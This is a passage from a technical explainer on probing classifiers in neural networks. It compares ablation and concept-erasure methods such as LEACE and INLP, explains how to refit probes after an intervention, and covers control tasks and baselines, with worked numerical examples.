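| Project out the class-mean difference | (x₁, 0) | −x₁, unrelated to the class | Both (0, 0) | 2 |
| LEACE | (x₁, x₁) | 0 for every input | Both (0, 0) | 1 |

The ordinary projection sets x₂ to 0, which also removes the part of x₂ that came from x₁ and is unrelated to the class. LEACE keeps this part because it replaces x₂ with the best estimate of x₂ from x₁.

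Ablating the probe's direction changes the activations the least, but it doesn't erase the class. The edited points lie on a line, at 1.5 and −0.5 for the positive class and at 0.5 and −1.5 for the negative class, so scoring them by their position on that line gives an AUROC of 0.75. The frozen probe gives every point a score of 0 in both this row and the LEACE row, so its scores can't be used to distinguish partial loss of class information from complete loss.

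LEACE removes fewer dimensions than INLP, and the difference is larger with more classes. *LEACE* repeated part of the BERT experiment with 18 parts of speech. After twenty rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, a probe still scored above the majority level. LEACE removed 17 dimensions.

### Directions with hardly any variance

Before ablating the direction of a probe trained on rescaled activations, the researcher has to convert the probe to raw ones. If entry i has mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ, and the probe's weight on the rescaled entry is zᵢ, then the same score on raw activations uses

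wᵢ = zᵢ/σᵢ and b_raw = b − Σ zᵢμᵢ/σᵢ

Dividing by σᵢ gives very large raw weights to entries that barely vary. Suppose two independent entries have standard deviations of 10 and 0.01. If their rescaled weights are 1 and 0.1, the first entry accounts for almost all of the variation in the score. But their raw weights are 0.1 and 10, so the raw direction points almost entirely along the second entry.

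Ablating that direction leaves the first entry almost unchanged. It changes the second entry from h₂ to about −0.01·h₁, which cancels the first entry's contribution to the score (0.1·h₁ − 10·0.01·h₁ = 0). The frozen probe therefore gives every input the same score, even though the entry with nearly all the signal is still there. A model that uses the first entry would presumably behave as before, and someone who saw no change might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

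Jiang checks for this by comparing the variance of h·u with the variance along random directions of length 1 at the same layer. The average over random directions is the sum of the variances of all entries divided by the number of entries, so the check needs no extra training or model runs. In the two-entry example, the random average is about 50 and the variance along the probe's direction is about 0.01.

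In most of Jiang's experiments, the variance along the probe's direction was tens of times that along a random one. The exception was a pretrained Mamba model that Jiang fine-tuned on the parity task, which asks whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones. For that model, the ratio averaged 1.0 and never exceeded 2.4. Ablating the direction lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.02%, but this doesn't prove that the model can do without it, because the ablation removed no more variance than ablating a random direction would. The same model lost most of its accuracy when Jiang deleted a large set of probe directions found by INLP.

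Jiang therefore disregards single-direction results when the ratio is below 3. That cutoff is a convention. A higher ratio shows that the ablation removed a noticeable amount of something, but not that it removed the property.

### Probes at a later layer

The constant-score result holds only where the researcher makes the edit. A probe at a later layer reads the edited activation plus everything that the layers in between have added to it. If m′ is the sum of those additions, the later probe's score is

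s′ = w·h′ + w·m′ + b

If the later probe uses the ablated direction, the first term is 0, but w·m′ can still vary with the input. A one-class output at a later layer is therefore an empirical result that the ablation doesn't guarantee. This output doesn't prove that the property is gone, because the ablation also removes the average of w·h from the score, and that shift alone may push the score past the threshold.

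Later layers often restore an erased property. Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at one layer of BERT and then trained new probes at every layer after it. When they erased it at one of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. When they erased it at a higher layer, the drop was 17 to 46 points. But when BERT was predicting a hidden word, erasing the information at the second layer left the later probes at 33% to 42% accuracy, not far above the 32% that comes from always predicting the most common part of speech.

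Elazar and colleagues point out that INLP removes only linearly readable information, so later layers can still use information encoded nonlinearly. They also left BERT's special tokens unedited, and attention may have carried some information from those tokens back to the edited ones.

Networks can also compensate for a missing component. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that take over a task when an ablation disables the head that normally does it. They cite *The Hydra Effect*, which found that this backup makes up about 70% of the lost contribution. The score of a probe after the backup head may then drop only slightly, even though the ablated head normally supplies most of the signal.

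To erase a property from every layer, *LEACE* fits an edit at the first layer, applies it, and runs the edited activations through the next layer before fitting the second edit. Edits fitted separately on the unmodified network may not fully erase the property, because each edit changes the activations that later layers produce.

### Side effects that move the scores

An ablation can move a probe's scores across the threshold without removing information about the property it detects, because it removes the average component along the ablated direction u. Suppose h·u averages 40 and varies little, and a second probe, for an unrelated property, has weights of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 with u. Ablating u lowers all the second probe's scores by about 4. If its class means were +2 and −2 with a standard deviation of 1, they fall to −2 and −6, and with a threshold of 0 the probe detects only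 2% of the positive examples. Setting the component along u to its mean instead of 0 avoids this shift.

The activation's length can also matter. Most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer, roughly by dividing each vector by its length. If an activation has length 100, with 80 along u and 60 perpendicular to it, ablating u leaves a vector of length 60. After normalisation, the remaining components are 100/60 = 1.67 times as large as they would be without the ablation.

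Ablating a direction u before the normalisation scales up the rest of the normalised activation h. Suppose a probe with weights w and a bias of −10 reads h, and w·h averages 8 for harmless requests and 12 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. If w is perpendicular to u and the ablation scales up the rest of h by a factor of 1.67, the averages rise to 13.3 and 20 and the standard deviation to 1.67. The classes are still 4 standard deviations apart, but the probe now labels 98% of the harmless requests harmful. *LEACE* avoids this particular problem by editing the activations after the normalisation.

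LEACE can make vectors longer, as in the small example, where it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). When the researchers applied it to every layer of some models, the activations grew until the outputs became NaN. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with an ordinary orthogonal projection, in the proportion needed to keep the total variance from rising.

More generally, the edited activations may be unlike any that the network produced in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes "hidden pathways", parts of a network that are inactive on natural activations but start to influence the output after an edit. A later probe's scores could then change because of a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Mean ablation doesn't rule this out, because if the two classes form separate clusters along u, their average lies in the gap between them,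 where there may be no real inputs.

### Comparing the methods

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from an ablation into deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or in a way that never occurred in training. Any replacement independent of the input deletes the same information, so a difference in damage between two such replacements must come from spoofing.

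They therefore search for the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions, starting from the mean and improving it by gradient descent. They tested this "optimal ablation" on GPT-2-small, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For the median component, it did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage from the usual methods on this task was therefore due to spoofing, though one task in one small model may not be typical.

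Optimal ablation doesn't help a frozen probe at the edited site, because replacing the whole activation with any constant gives the same score for every input. It should help probes at later layers, where spoofing can shift the scores.

The practical literature mostly supports this order. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled than zero ablation, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. They say that patching from other prompts tends to keep the model closer to normal than either. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero ablation so aggressive that the reduced model needed more components to perform well. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that published studies often don't state the replacement value and the reference inputs explicitly.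 Without them, a reader can't work out which constant a frozen probe should have given.

| Method | Frozen probe's score at the edited site | Keeps the mean activation? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of a component | s − w·a | No | Shifts every score |
| Mean ablation of a component | s − w·(a − ā) | Yes, for the reference inputs | Keeps whatever the reference inputs share |
| Resampling a component | s − w·a + w·a(x′) | Yes, on average | Inserts another input's information |
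| Directional ablation of w | b | No | Leaves the property along other directions |
| The same, set to the mean | w·μ + b | Yes | Leaves the property along other directions |
| INLP | b, if the probe is in the series | No | Removes many directions at once |
| LEACE, two classes | w·μ + b for a least-squares probe | Yes | Can lengthen the activations |

The choice of ablation method can change the conclusion even when both methods remove all linearly readable information. *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from Meta, and measured how well the model still predicted text. The unedited model needed 0.69 bits per byte, where lower is better. It needed 1.73 after LEACE and 3.24 after an orthogonal projection with the same guarantee. A researcher who had only the 3.24 figure would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on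 parts of speech.

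## Refitting the probe after the intervention

When a new threshold doesn't restore a probe's accuracy, the probe's weights may no longer suit the activations. A researcher can check this by training a new probe on activations recorded after the intervention. Jiang recommends doing so before interpreting any ablation, since it requires fitting only one more probe.

### Procedure and possible outcomes

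The aim is to compare two probes that differ only because of the intervention:

1. Collect labelled inputs that played no part in training the frozen probe, choosing the ablated direction or fitting the eraser.
2. Run them through both the original and the changed network, and record the same tensor at the same layer and token position.
3. Split the inputs once into training, validation and test sets, and use this split for both networks.
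4. Train one probe on each network's activations. Recompute the rescaling each time, and search the same range of penalties on the validation set.
5. On the test set, measure the frozen probe, the frozen probe with a new threshold, and both new probes.

The new probe for the original network is the baseline. The frozen probe may have had more training data than the refit probe, so comparing the refit probe's accuracy with the frozen probe's old accuracy could exaggerate the damage.

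The penalty search is worth repeating because the best value can change. For example, an ablation may leave the signal only in a small difference between two nearly identical entries, which a probe needs large weights to extract.

Tokens from the same text should be on the same side of the train/test split. Jiang trains one probe on all token positions of a layer but assigns whole sequences to either the training or the test set.

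The layer should also stay fixed. In Jiang's experiments on bracket depth, probes reached exactly 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on the random seed. For one type of model, it was layer 2 in some runs and layer 3 in others. Ablating the probe's direction reduced the model's above-chance accuracy by 12% to 14% at one of these layers and had no effect at the other. Jiang therefore uses the shallowest layer whose probe is within half a point of the best. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded one of their older plots because they had chosen its layer by test accuracy.

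The table lists what can happen when the frozen probe predicts one class for every input. "Old" means the baseline's balanced accuracy, and "chance" means 50%.

| Threshold refit | Full refit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | The scores shifted and the signal is intact |
| Chance | Old | The signal is readable along another direction |
| In between | Same as threshold refit | The scores shifted and the signal is weaker |
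| In between | Higher than threshold refit | The scores shifted and the old weights are out of date |
| Chance | Chance | No linear signal, a signal too weak for this much data, or a failed fit |
| Old | Chance | The full refit's training failed |

A threshold refit keeps the probe's weights frozen and changes only the bias. A full refit can reach the same solution, so with enough data it should do at least as well. On small samples it can easily do much worse, because it estimates thousands of numbers instead of one. If it does, the researcher should fix its training before concluding anything about the network.

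### Why refitted probes often survive an ablation

In Jiang's example h = (y, y), a refitted probe loses nothing when an ablation deletes the entry that the frozen probe used.

The refit succeeds only because the frozen probe gave no weight to the other entry. With a penalty on squared weights, logistic regression would give both entries equal weight. Ablating the direction (1, 1) would then turn (y, y) into (0, 0), and no refit could succeed.

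In general, let δ be the difference between the class means and u the ablated direction, with length 1. The ablation changes the difference between the means to

δ′ = δ − (δ·u)u

This is zero only if u is parallel to δ. A trained probe usually has a different direction, because it gives less weight to noisy entries.

Suppose both entries hold y = ±1 plus noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first entry and 2 in the second. The best probe has weights proportional to (4, 1) and an accuracy of 86.8%. After we ablate this probe's direction, the best new probe has weights proportional to (−1, 4) and an accuracy of 64.5%. The separation between the classes falls from 2.24 to 0.74 standard deviations.

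If the noise is ten times smaller, the separation is 22.4 before the ablation and 7.4 after it. The ablation still removes two thirds of the separation, but the refitted probe's accuracy is 99.99%. A refitted probe can therefore return to 100% accuracy despite a large loss of signal. Adding noise to the activations, or comparing separations instead of accuracies, would reveal the loss.

### The evidence from small networks

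Jiang tested refitting on five kinds of network, each with four layers and 128 entries per activation vector. They were a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs called LSTM and GRU. Jiang trained each on three tasks that require it to keep track of something while reading a sequence:

- Parity: whether the number of ones so far is odd or even.
- Permutations: the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of three objects, with six possible answers.
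- Bracket depth: how many brackets are currently open, from 0 to 10.

Training each combination with four random seeds gave 60 networks. Jiang fitted a probe in each, removed the probe's direction and fitted another. In 58 networks, the second probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first's. The other two were both Mamba networks trained on parity, and the accuracies differed substantially in only one of them.

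For the transformer on bracket depth, probe accuracy at the first layer was 1.000 before and after the intervention, and accuracy this high could hide a loss. The parity result for Mamba, 0.987 before and 0.988 after, is somewhat better evidence because the probe had room to improve or decline. Jiang also removed every direction that the multi-class probes used (ten for the eleven bracket depths), and refitted probes still recovered.

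Making the refits fail took many more rounds of removal. Jiang used INLP to remove up to 100 of the 128 dimensions. On bracket depth, none of the five designs fell to chance within this limit. New probes still averaged between 31% and 45%, while chance was 9%. For LSTMs trained on parity, new probes still averaged 86% after 100 removals. In larger pretrained models with 768 entries per vector, only 4 of 16 runs fell to chance within 256 removals.

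These networks are small and their tasks are artificial, so the figure of 58 out of 60 may not hold for something like a harmfulness probe in a large language model. But the algebra gives no reason to expect that ablating a probe's own direction would erase a property in a large model either.

### Checkpoints from reinforcement learning

The same comparison is harder to interpret for fine-tuning, where there is no single direction to remove. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared checkpoints from reinforcement learning with a reward for writing code. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, dropping at every successive checkpoint, and the refitted probe's score fell almost as steadily to 0.792.

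They conclude that the fixed probe became less compatible with later checkpoints, but caution that the comparison doesn't separate rotation from information loss. Even the 0.078 that refitting recovered is ambiguous, because they did not report refitting the thresholds alone. If new biases for the candidate items alone would have recovered all of it, the directions need not have changed.

Another experiment in the same paper adds to the doubt. A probe on held-out data showed no detectable trend over 2,400 steps of this kind of training, although the model's accuracy at recalling items fell from 0.590 to 0.510. The paper's public release lacks the raw data for its step-by-step results, so outsiders can't yet resolve the difference. The frozen probe's decline is the more secure finding because that probe's weights never changed.

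### When no linear probe can succeed

If the refitted probe also predicts one class for every input, the intervention may have worked. *LEACE* proves that the mean activation is the same in every class if and only if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. This state is called linear guardedness. Log loss and the hinge loss of support vector machines are both convex.

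To prove this for two classes, suppose first that both have mean activation μ, and take any linear score s = w·h + b. For a convex loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score (Jensen's inequality). That average score is w·μ + b in both classes. The linear predictor's loss is therefore at least that of a constant predictor that outputs w·μ + b for every input, and so at least that of the best constant predictor.

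For the converse, suppose the means μ₊ and μ₋ differ. Start from the best constant predictor under log loss, which has w = 0 and outputs the base rate π. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to w is the average of (π − y)h, where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. This works out as

gradient = π(1 − π)(μ₋ − μ₊)

The gradient isn't zero, so moving w a small step in the direction of μ₊ − μ₋ lowers the loss. The constant predictor was therefore not the best linear predictor.

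After perfect erasure, logistic regression with unlimited data would return w = 0 and a bias equal to the log odds of the base rate. If 60% of the examples are positive, this probe labels every input positive. With equal classes and limited data, the fitted weights are noise, and the probe tends to predict a mix of both classes and be right about half the time. A refitted probe that predicts only one class can therefore result from successful erasure or from faulty training, and the planted-signal test helps to distinguish the two.

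*LEACE* successfully erased gender from vectors that the language model BERT produced for short biographies. New logistic regression probes could then predict gender no better than chance. A classifier for profession still had an accuracy of 77.3%, down from 79.3%, so most of the other information had survived.

In Jiang's experiments, INLP had to remove 66 directions on average from one version of Mamba before probes for parity fell to chance. Parity has two classes, so by the theorem, a single projection along the difference between their means would have achieved linear guardedness. INLP needed more rounds because it removes the direction of the probe's weights w, which generally point in a different direction from that difference. The count therefore doesn't show that the network stored parity 66 times.

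### Limits of the theorem

A linear probe can beat chance even when the class means are equal, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose class A always has an activation of 0, while class B has −1 with probability 3/4 and 3 with probability 1/4, so both means are 0. A probe that predicts B when the activation is below −0.5 and A otherwise gets all of A and three quarters of B right. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy is 87.5%.

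Logistic regression would fail to learn this rule and would output 0.5 for every input. With limited data, it would give the activation a tiny positive or negative weight, and its AUROC for class B would be 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the sign. The scores are therefore worth plotting if a refitted probe's log loss is no better than a constant predictor's but its AUROC is far from 0.5.

Accuracy can be even higher when the data are more skewed. If class B is at −1 in 99% of cases and at 99 in the rest, the means are still equal and the same rule is right 99.5% of the time. *LEACE* shows that guardedness is equivalent to statistical parity, which it defines as each class having the same average score. In the first example, the average scores are equal, but the rule labels 75% of class B and none of class A as B.

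Two classes can have equal means over a whole dataset but different means within parts of it. Suppose harmful requests score +1 and harmless ones −1 on one topic, and the signs are reversed on another topic of the same size. The overall means are equal, but a probe trained on either topic alone would classify that topic perfectly.

In the biographies, the profession classifier's rate of correct detections differed between men and women by 0.198 before the erasure (a root mean square over professions). The gap fell to 0.084 after the erasure, but refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised it to 0.158. The erasure had equalised the average vectors of men and women overall but not within each profession, which may explain why the gap grew again.

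### Separate data for the eraser

A linear probe trained on the examples used to fit the eraser can't learn to distinguish the classes, even if the erasure fails on new inputs. The eraser makes the class means exactly equal on those examples, so by the theorem, the best linear probe on them is a constant predictor.

Results on new data can be very different. Suppose the activations have 1,000 entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the class means are 4 apart. An eraser estimates the difference between the means from 1,000 examples of each class and projects it out. The error in each entry is small, but together the errors form a vector about 1.4 long. The estimated direction is therefore off by about 19°, and the class means of new activations are still 1.3 apart after the projection. An ideal linear probe would classify 75% of the new activations correctly.

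The problem gets worse if the sample used to fit the eraser is split into training and test halves for the probe. The class means are equal over both halves together, so any difference in the training half is matched by an opposite difference in the test half. In this example, a probe that scores inputs along the training half's difference would have an AUROC of about 0.16 on the test half. A value this far below 0.5 after erasure suggests that the eraser was fitted on data that included the test set.

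*LEACE* avoids the problem in its language-model experiments by fitting the eraser on about 4.2 million tokens and evaluating on another 4.2 million. With a smaller dataset, the researcher needs separate inputs for fitting the eraser, training the new probe and testing that probe.

### A mixed case, worked through

An intervention can shift the scores and remove part of the signal at the same time. Let y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the activations have two entries:

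h₁ = 2y + noise, h₂ = y + noise

The noise in the two entries is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1. The best weights are w = (2, 1), with a bias of 0. The score 2h₁ + h₂ averages +5 or −5, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of √5. The accuracy is Φ(√5) = 98.7%.

The intervention sets h₁ to 0 and adds 4 to h₂. The frozen probe's score is now just h₂, which averages 5 for positive examples and 3 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The probe labels 99.9% of inputs positive, and its accuracy falls to 50.1%. Its AUROC is still 0.92.

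A new threshold of 4 raises accuracy to Φ(1) = 84.1%. A full refit can't do better, because h₂ is the only entry that still varies. Linear readability has therefore fallen from 98.7% to 84.1%. Of the 48.7 points that the frozen probe lost, the misplaced threshold accounts for 34.1 and the missing signal for 14.6.

The two refits give different results if we change the intervention slightly, so that it removes 2y from h₁ but leaves the noise, and still adds 4 to h₂. The frozen probe then multiplies pure noise by 2 and adds the result to the useful entry.

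| | Before | h₁ set to 0 | h₁ reduced to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, share predicted positive | 50% | 99.9% | 94.9% |
| Frozen probe, AUROC | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Frozen probe, accuracy | 98.7% | 50.1% | 53.9% |
| Threshold refit, accuracy | 98.7% | 84.1% | 67.3% |
| Full refit, accuracy | 98.7% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Both interventions remove the same amount of linear signal, but in the last column the threshold refit recovers only 13.4 points. The full refit recovers another 16.9 by no longer using h₁, and the remaining 14.6 are permanently lost. A researcher who stopped at the threshold refit would have attributed more than twice the real loss to the intervention.

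### Non-linear refits

Activations can still encode a property after every linear refit has failed. Let a be +1 or −1 at random, independently of y, and let h = (a, a·y). Both class means are (0, 0), so the best linear predictor under log loss is constant. But the product of the two entries is a²y = y, which a small neural network can compute.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) write in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that none of the linear erasure methods, including INLP and LEACE, withstands non-linear probes. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that a non-linear probe can easily recover a concept after linear erasure. Language models are also non-linear, so their later layers might be able to use what remains of the concept.

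In one of Jiang's networks, a Mamba network trained on parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer reduced a new linear probe's accuracy to 51.4%, where chance was 50%, but the network still solved the task. Little more than the output stage follows that layer, so the layer must still have encoded parity in some form. A final normalisation, which is non-linear, may have made parity linearly readable again, or the new probe may have missed a weak linear signal. This was the only such case among the 60 networks.

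For a non-linear refit, a researcher can replace the linear probe with a small multi-layer perceptron and keep the rest of the procedure, including the baseline on the original network. Jiang used one with 256 hidden units on unablated activations. It gained at most 0.75 percentage points over the linear probes at the layers where they worked best, and about 6 points at the first layer of Mamba on bracket depth. These small gains don't show what a non-linear probe would find after an ablation, because linear erasure removes exactly the information that linear probes can read and may leave information that only a non-linear probe can read.

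A successful non-linear refit shows that the information is present in the activations, but the probe may be computing much of the answer itself. For example, a large enough probe could learn to calculate parity from activations that only store every bit of the input. Training the same probe on the network's input embeddings shows how well it can predict the answer from the input alone.

If a non-linear probe fails when refitted, that is evidence only about the kind of probe the researcher tried. Some erasers apply a fixed non-linear transformation, called a kernel, and erase the concept linearly in the transformed space. Akbari and colleagues point out that these protect only against probes that are linear in that same space. *LEACE* cites similar findings and conjectures that nobody can block every non-linear probe without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data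 arose. In the worst case, the activations could hold the concept in encrypted form, and no practical probe would find it.

Stricter erasure is possible but seems harder to achieve. Simai and colleagues train a network to compress each activation into a code that is statistically independent of the concept, while a second network reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. They prove that no method can recover the concept from the code if the independence is exact, but ordinary training on limited data doesn't guarantee exact independence.

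On the BERT biographies, classifiers trained on the codes predicted gender with about 56% accuracy, which the paper describes as roughly chance. Profession accuracy was about 74%, compared with 77.3% for LEACE, although the two experiments differ in their details. In a LLaMA model, gender accuracy was still around 63% at the setting the paper highlights.

### Refits that read a correlated property

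A refitted probe can also succeed after the property is gone by detecting something correlated with it. The refitted truth probe in *The Truth Was Never Gone* relied on such a correlation.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe may use correlated features even when it gains no accuracy from them. They proved this for classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same solution if the classes are separable and training continues long enough.

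For example, suppose the probe detects negation words in a sentence pair from activations with two entries. The sign of the first entry depends only on negation, and the second entry depends only on whether the two sentences contradict each other. In most pairs, the activation is (1, 1) when negation and contradiction are both present or (−1, −1) when both are absent. In the other pairs, it is (3, −1) when only negation is present or (−3, 1) when only contradiction is.

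The first entry alone separates the classes perfectly with a margin of 1, but weights proportional to (1, 1) do so with a larger margin of 1.41. The probe therefore gives contradiction as much weight as negation.

Ablating this probe's direction damages both entries. The activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) become (0, 0), which erases both contradiction and negation from most pairs. The other two activations become (2, −2) and (−2, 2), from which negation can still be read perfectly.

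Kumar and colleagues observed this kind of damage in real text. They trained a classifier to detect contradictions on data that gave it no reason to use negation words, then applied INLP to remove negation from its activations. Removing negation should not have affected this classifier, but its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP. A researcher who saw only this drop would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on negation. If a refitted probe fails after many rounds of INLP, the removal may have destroyed far more than the target property.

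The correlation also limits how far the refitted probe's accuracy can fall. Suppose an intervention removes negation completely, and negation and contradiction agree in 80% of sentence pairs. A refitted probe can still reach 80% by using contradiction to predict negation. Kumar and colleagues tested another removal method, which trains the network against a probe, and found that probe accuracy stopped falling at about the level the correlation allows. They add that accuracy at this level doesn't prove complete removal either, since a network that still encodes some of the concept can yield the same accuracy. Their contradiction classifier did still depend on negation.

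To test for this, a researcher can refit the probe on data in which the correlated property never varies, for instance only on pairs that contradict each other. If accuracy stays above chance, contradiction can't be the cause. But this subset has unequal classes, since 80% of its pairs contain negation. A probe that has learned nothing about negation will label every pair as containing it and be right 80% of the time, so balanced accuracy or AUROC is a better metric. The researcher can also keep both kinds of pair and sample equal numbers from the four combinations of negation and contradiction. Contradiction then no longer predicts negation, and both classes are equally common.

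## Control probes and baselines

A refitted probe that scores 62% after an ablation may be detecting a weak trace of the property, memorising something about the inputs, or relying on prompt length. A control probe helps distinguish between these explanations because the researcher knows in advance what it could detect.

| Question | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Could the probe be memorising? | Random labels attached to words or templates | The control probe scores nearly as high as the real one |
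| Does the score need the trained network? | Majority class, surface features, an untrained network | The baseline scores as high as the probe |
| What does the pipeline output when there is nothing to find? | Shuffled labels | The shuffled-label probe beats chance |
| Did the intervention damage everything? | A probe for an unrelated property on the same edited activations | The unrelated probe fails too |
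| Is the effect specific to the chosen directions? | Random directions or subspaces of the same size | Removing them has the same effect |

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe gives each word one of 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn in roughly the proportions of the real tags, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The random tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word from its activation and memorising its tag. It has to guess the tags of words that never occurred in training.

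Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

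All four probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP is almost as accurate on the meaningless one. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo's activations encode parts of speech. Dropout, which sets random inputs to zero during training, was then the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. For an MLP with two hidden layers, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

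Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may arise because words are easier to identify there.

The same idea works for properties of whole prompts. If a dataset of harmful and harmless requests comes from 200 templates, the researcher can give each template a random label and test the probe on new requests from the same templates. High accuracy shows that the probe can memorise templates, so the test on the actual harmful and harmless labels should use templates the probe was not trained on.

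### Objections to selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but reject the control task. The control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in real English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns a word's tag from the training data and guesses the most common tag for new words. They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since learning a language involves memorising many words.

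Their deeper objection is to the distinction between finding a property in the activations and learning the task. They define probing as estimating mutual information, which is how much the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe's held-out loss gives a lower bound on this quantity, and better probes tighten it. On this view, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

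It is hard to evaluate interventions such as fine-tuning by measuring how much information the activations contain. Pimentel and colleagues prove that a sentence's activations contain exactly as much information about its tags as the sentence does, provided that different sentences always get different activations. Most fine-tuning would presumably preserve that condition, so an ideal probe would report no change even if fine-tuning had greatly rearranged the activations. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers want to know how easily a property can be extracted, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

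In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. They trained the same probes on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's control accuracy was 48.8% on the trained model and 35.8% on the random one. For an MLP probe, the figures were 69.6% and 45.7%. Control accuracy therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recognise words from the activations.

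Their own method shows how misleading this can be. They train a short sequence of vectors, placed before the text, that makes GPT-2 itself output the label, so there is no separate classifier. This method scored worst of their three on selectivity, at 19.8 compared with 40.8 for the linear probe. Yet on the random model, its accuracy on real tags was only 13.1%, barely above the 12.6% from always choosing the most common tag, while the linear probe reached 38.8%.

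A probe that predicts one class for every input can also have positive selectivity. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the most common tag covers 12.6% of the words in the real task and 6.6% in the control task. A probe that always predicted the most common tag would therefore have a selectivity of 6.0, which is higher than any of their three methods achieved on the random model.

The control accuracy is still useful if the researcher reports it separately instead of only subtracting it. It measures how well this probe can memorise from these activations. Because it depends on the activations, it also helps show what an intervention removed. If an ablation lowers the accuracy on real tags from 97% to 60% but leaves the accuracy on random tags at 71%, the probe can still recognise the words, and the ablation probably removed something more specific. If both accuracies fall, the ablation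 may have removed word identity along with the tags.

### Baselines that need no trained network

The simplest baseline is to predict the majority class every time, and for some tasks this explains the whole score. Li and colleagues tested whether probes could tell if two phrases refer to the same thing. On the random version of GPT-2, all three methods scored 78.33%, exactly the share of the most common answer, so they had almost certainly learned to give that answer every time. The linear probe on the trained model scored 81.2%, only 2.9 points higher.

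Surface features of the text, such as its length, its words or a token's position, can also predict the label. Suppose half of the prompts in a balanced test set are long, and 70% of the long prompts but only 30% of the short ones are harmful. A classifier that uses only whether a prompt is long has an AUROC of 0.70. If a probe refitted after an ablation also has an AUROC of 0.70, the researcher can't yet claim that any information about harmfulness survived beyond what length provides. Training a logistic regression on prompt length and word counts takes seconds and shows how well those features alone predict the label.

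Pimentel and colleagues used fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every sentence, as a surface baseline. In English, a word's tag has an entropy of 3.61 bits, which is the uncertainty before seeing any input. A probe on fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits, and a probe on BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23. BERT's use of context therefore accounted for only 0.16 bits of the reduction. BERT beat fastText in five of the eleven languages they tested.

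In the other six languages, BERT did slightly worse than the baseline, by up to 0.13 bits in Turkish. BERT's activations can't actually contain less information than the baseline if they also identify the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume. They attribute the deficit to training the probes on limited data. Likewise, when a refitted probe does slightly worse than word counts, the deficit can come from the fit.

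An untrained network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much a probe can extract without anything the network learned. Random layers still preserve much of the information in the input, which explains why the linear probe reached 38.8% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, compared with 89.6% on the trained GPT-2. If ablating part of the trained model lowered a refitted probe's accuracy to about 39%, the probe would still be far above the majority-class baseline, but it would be getting no more usable information than random layers provide.

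### Shuffled labels

To see what a probe outputs when there is no signal, the researcher can shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. The inputs and the base rate stay the same, but the labels are no longer related to the activations.

With enough data, a probe trained on shuffled labels should approach a constant output, as a refitted probe does after perfect erasure. Shuffling gives both classes the same expected activation, so the ideal weights are zero and any nonzero weights the probe learns are noise.

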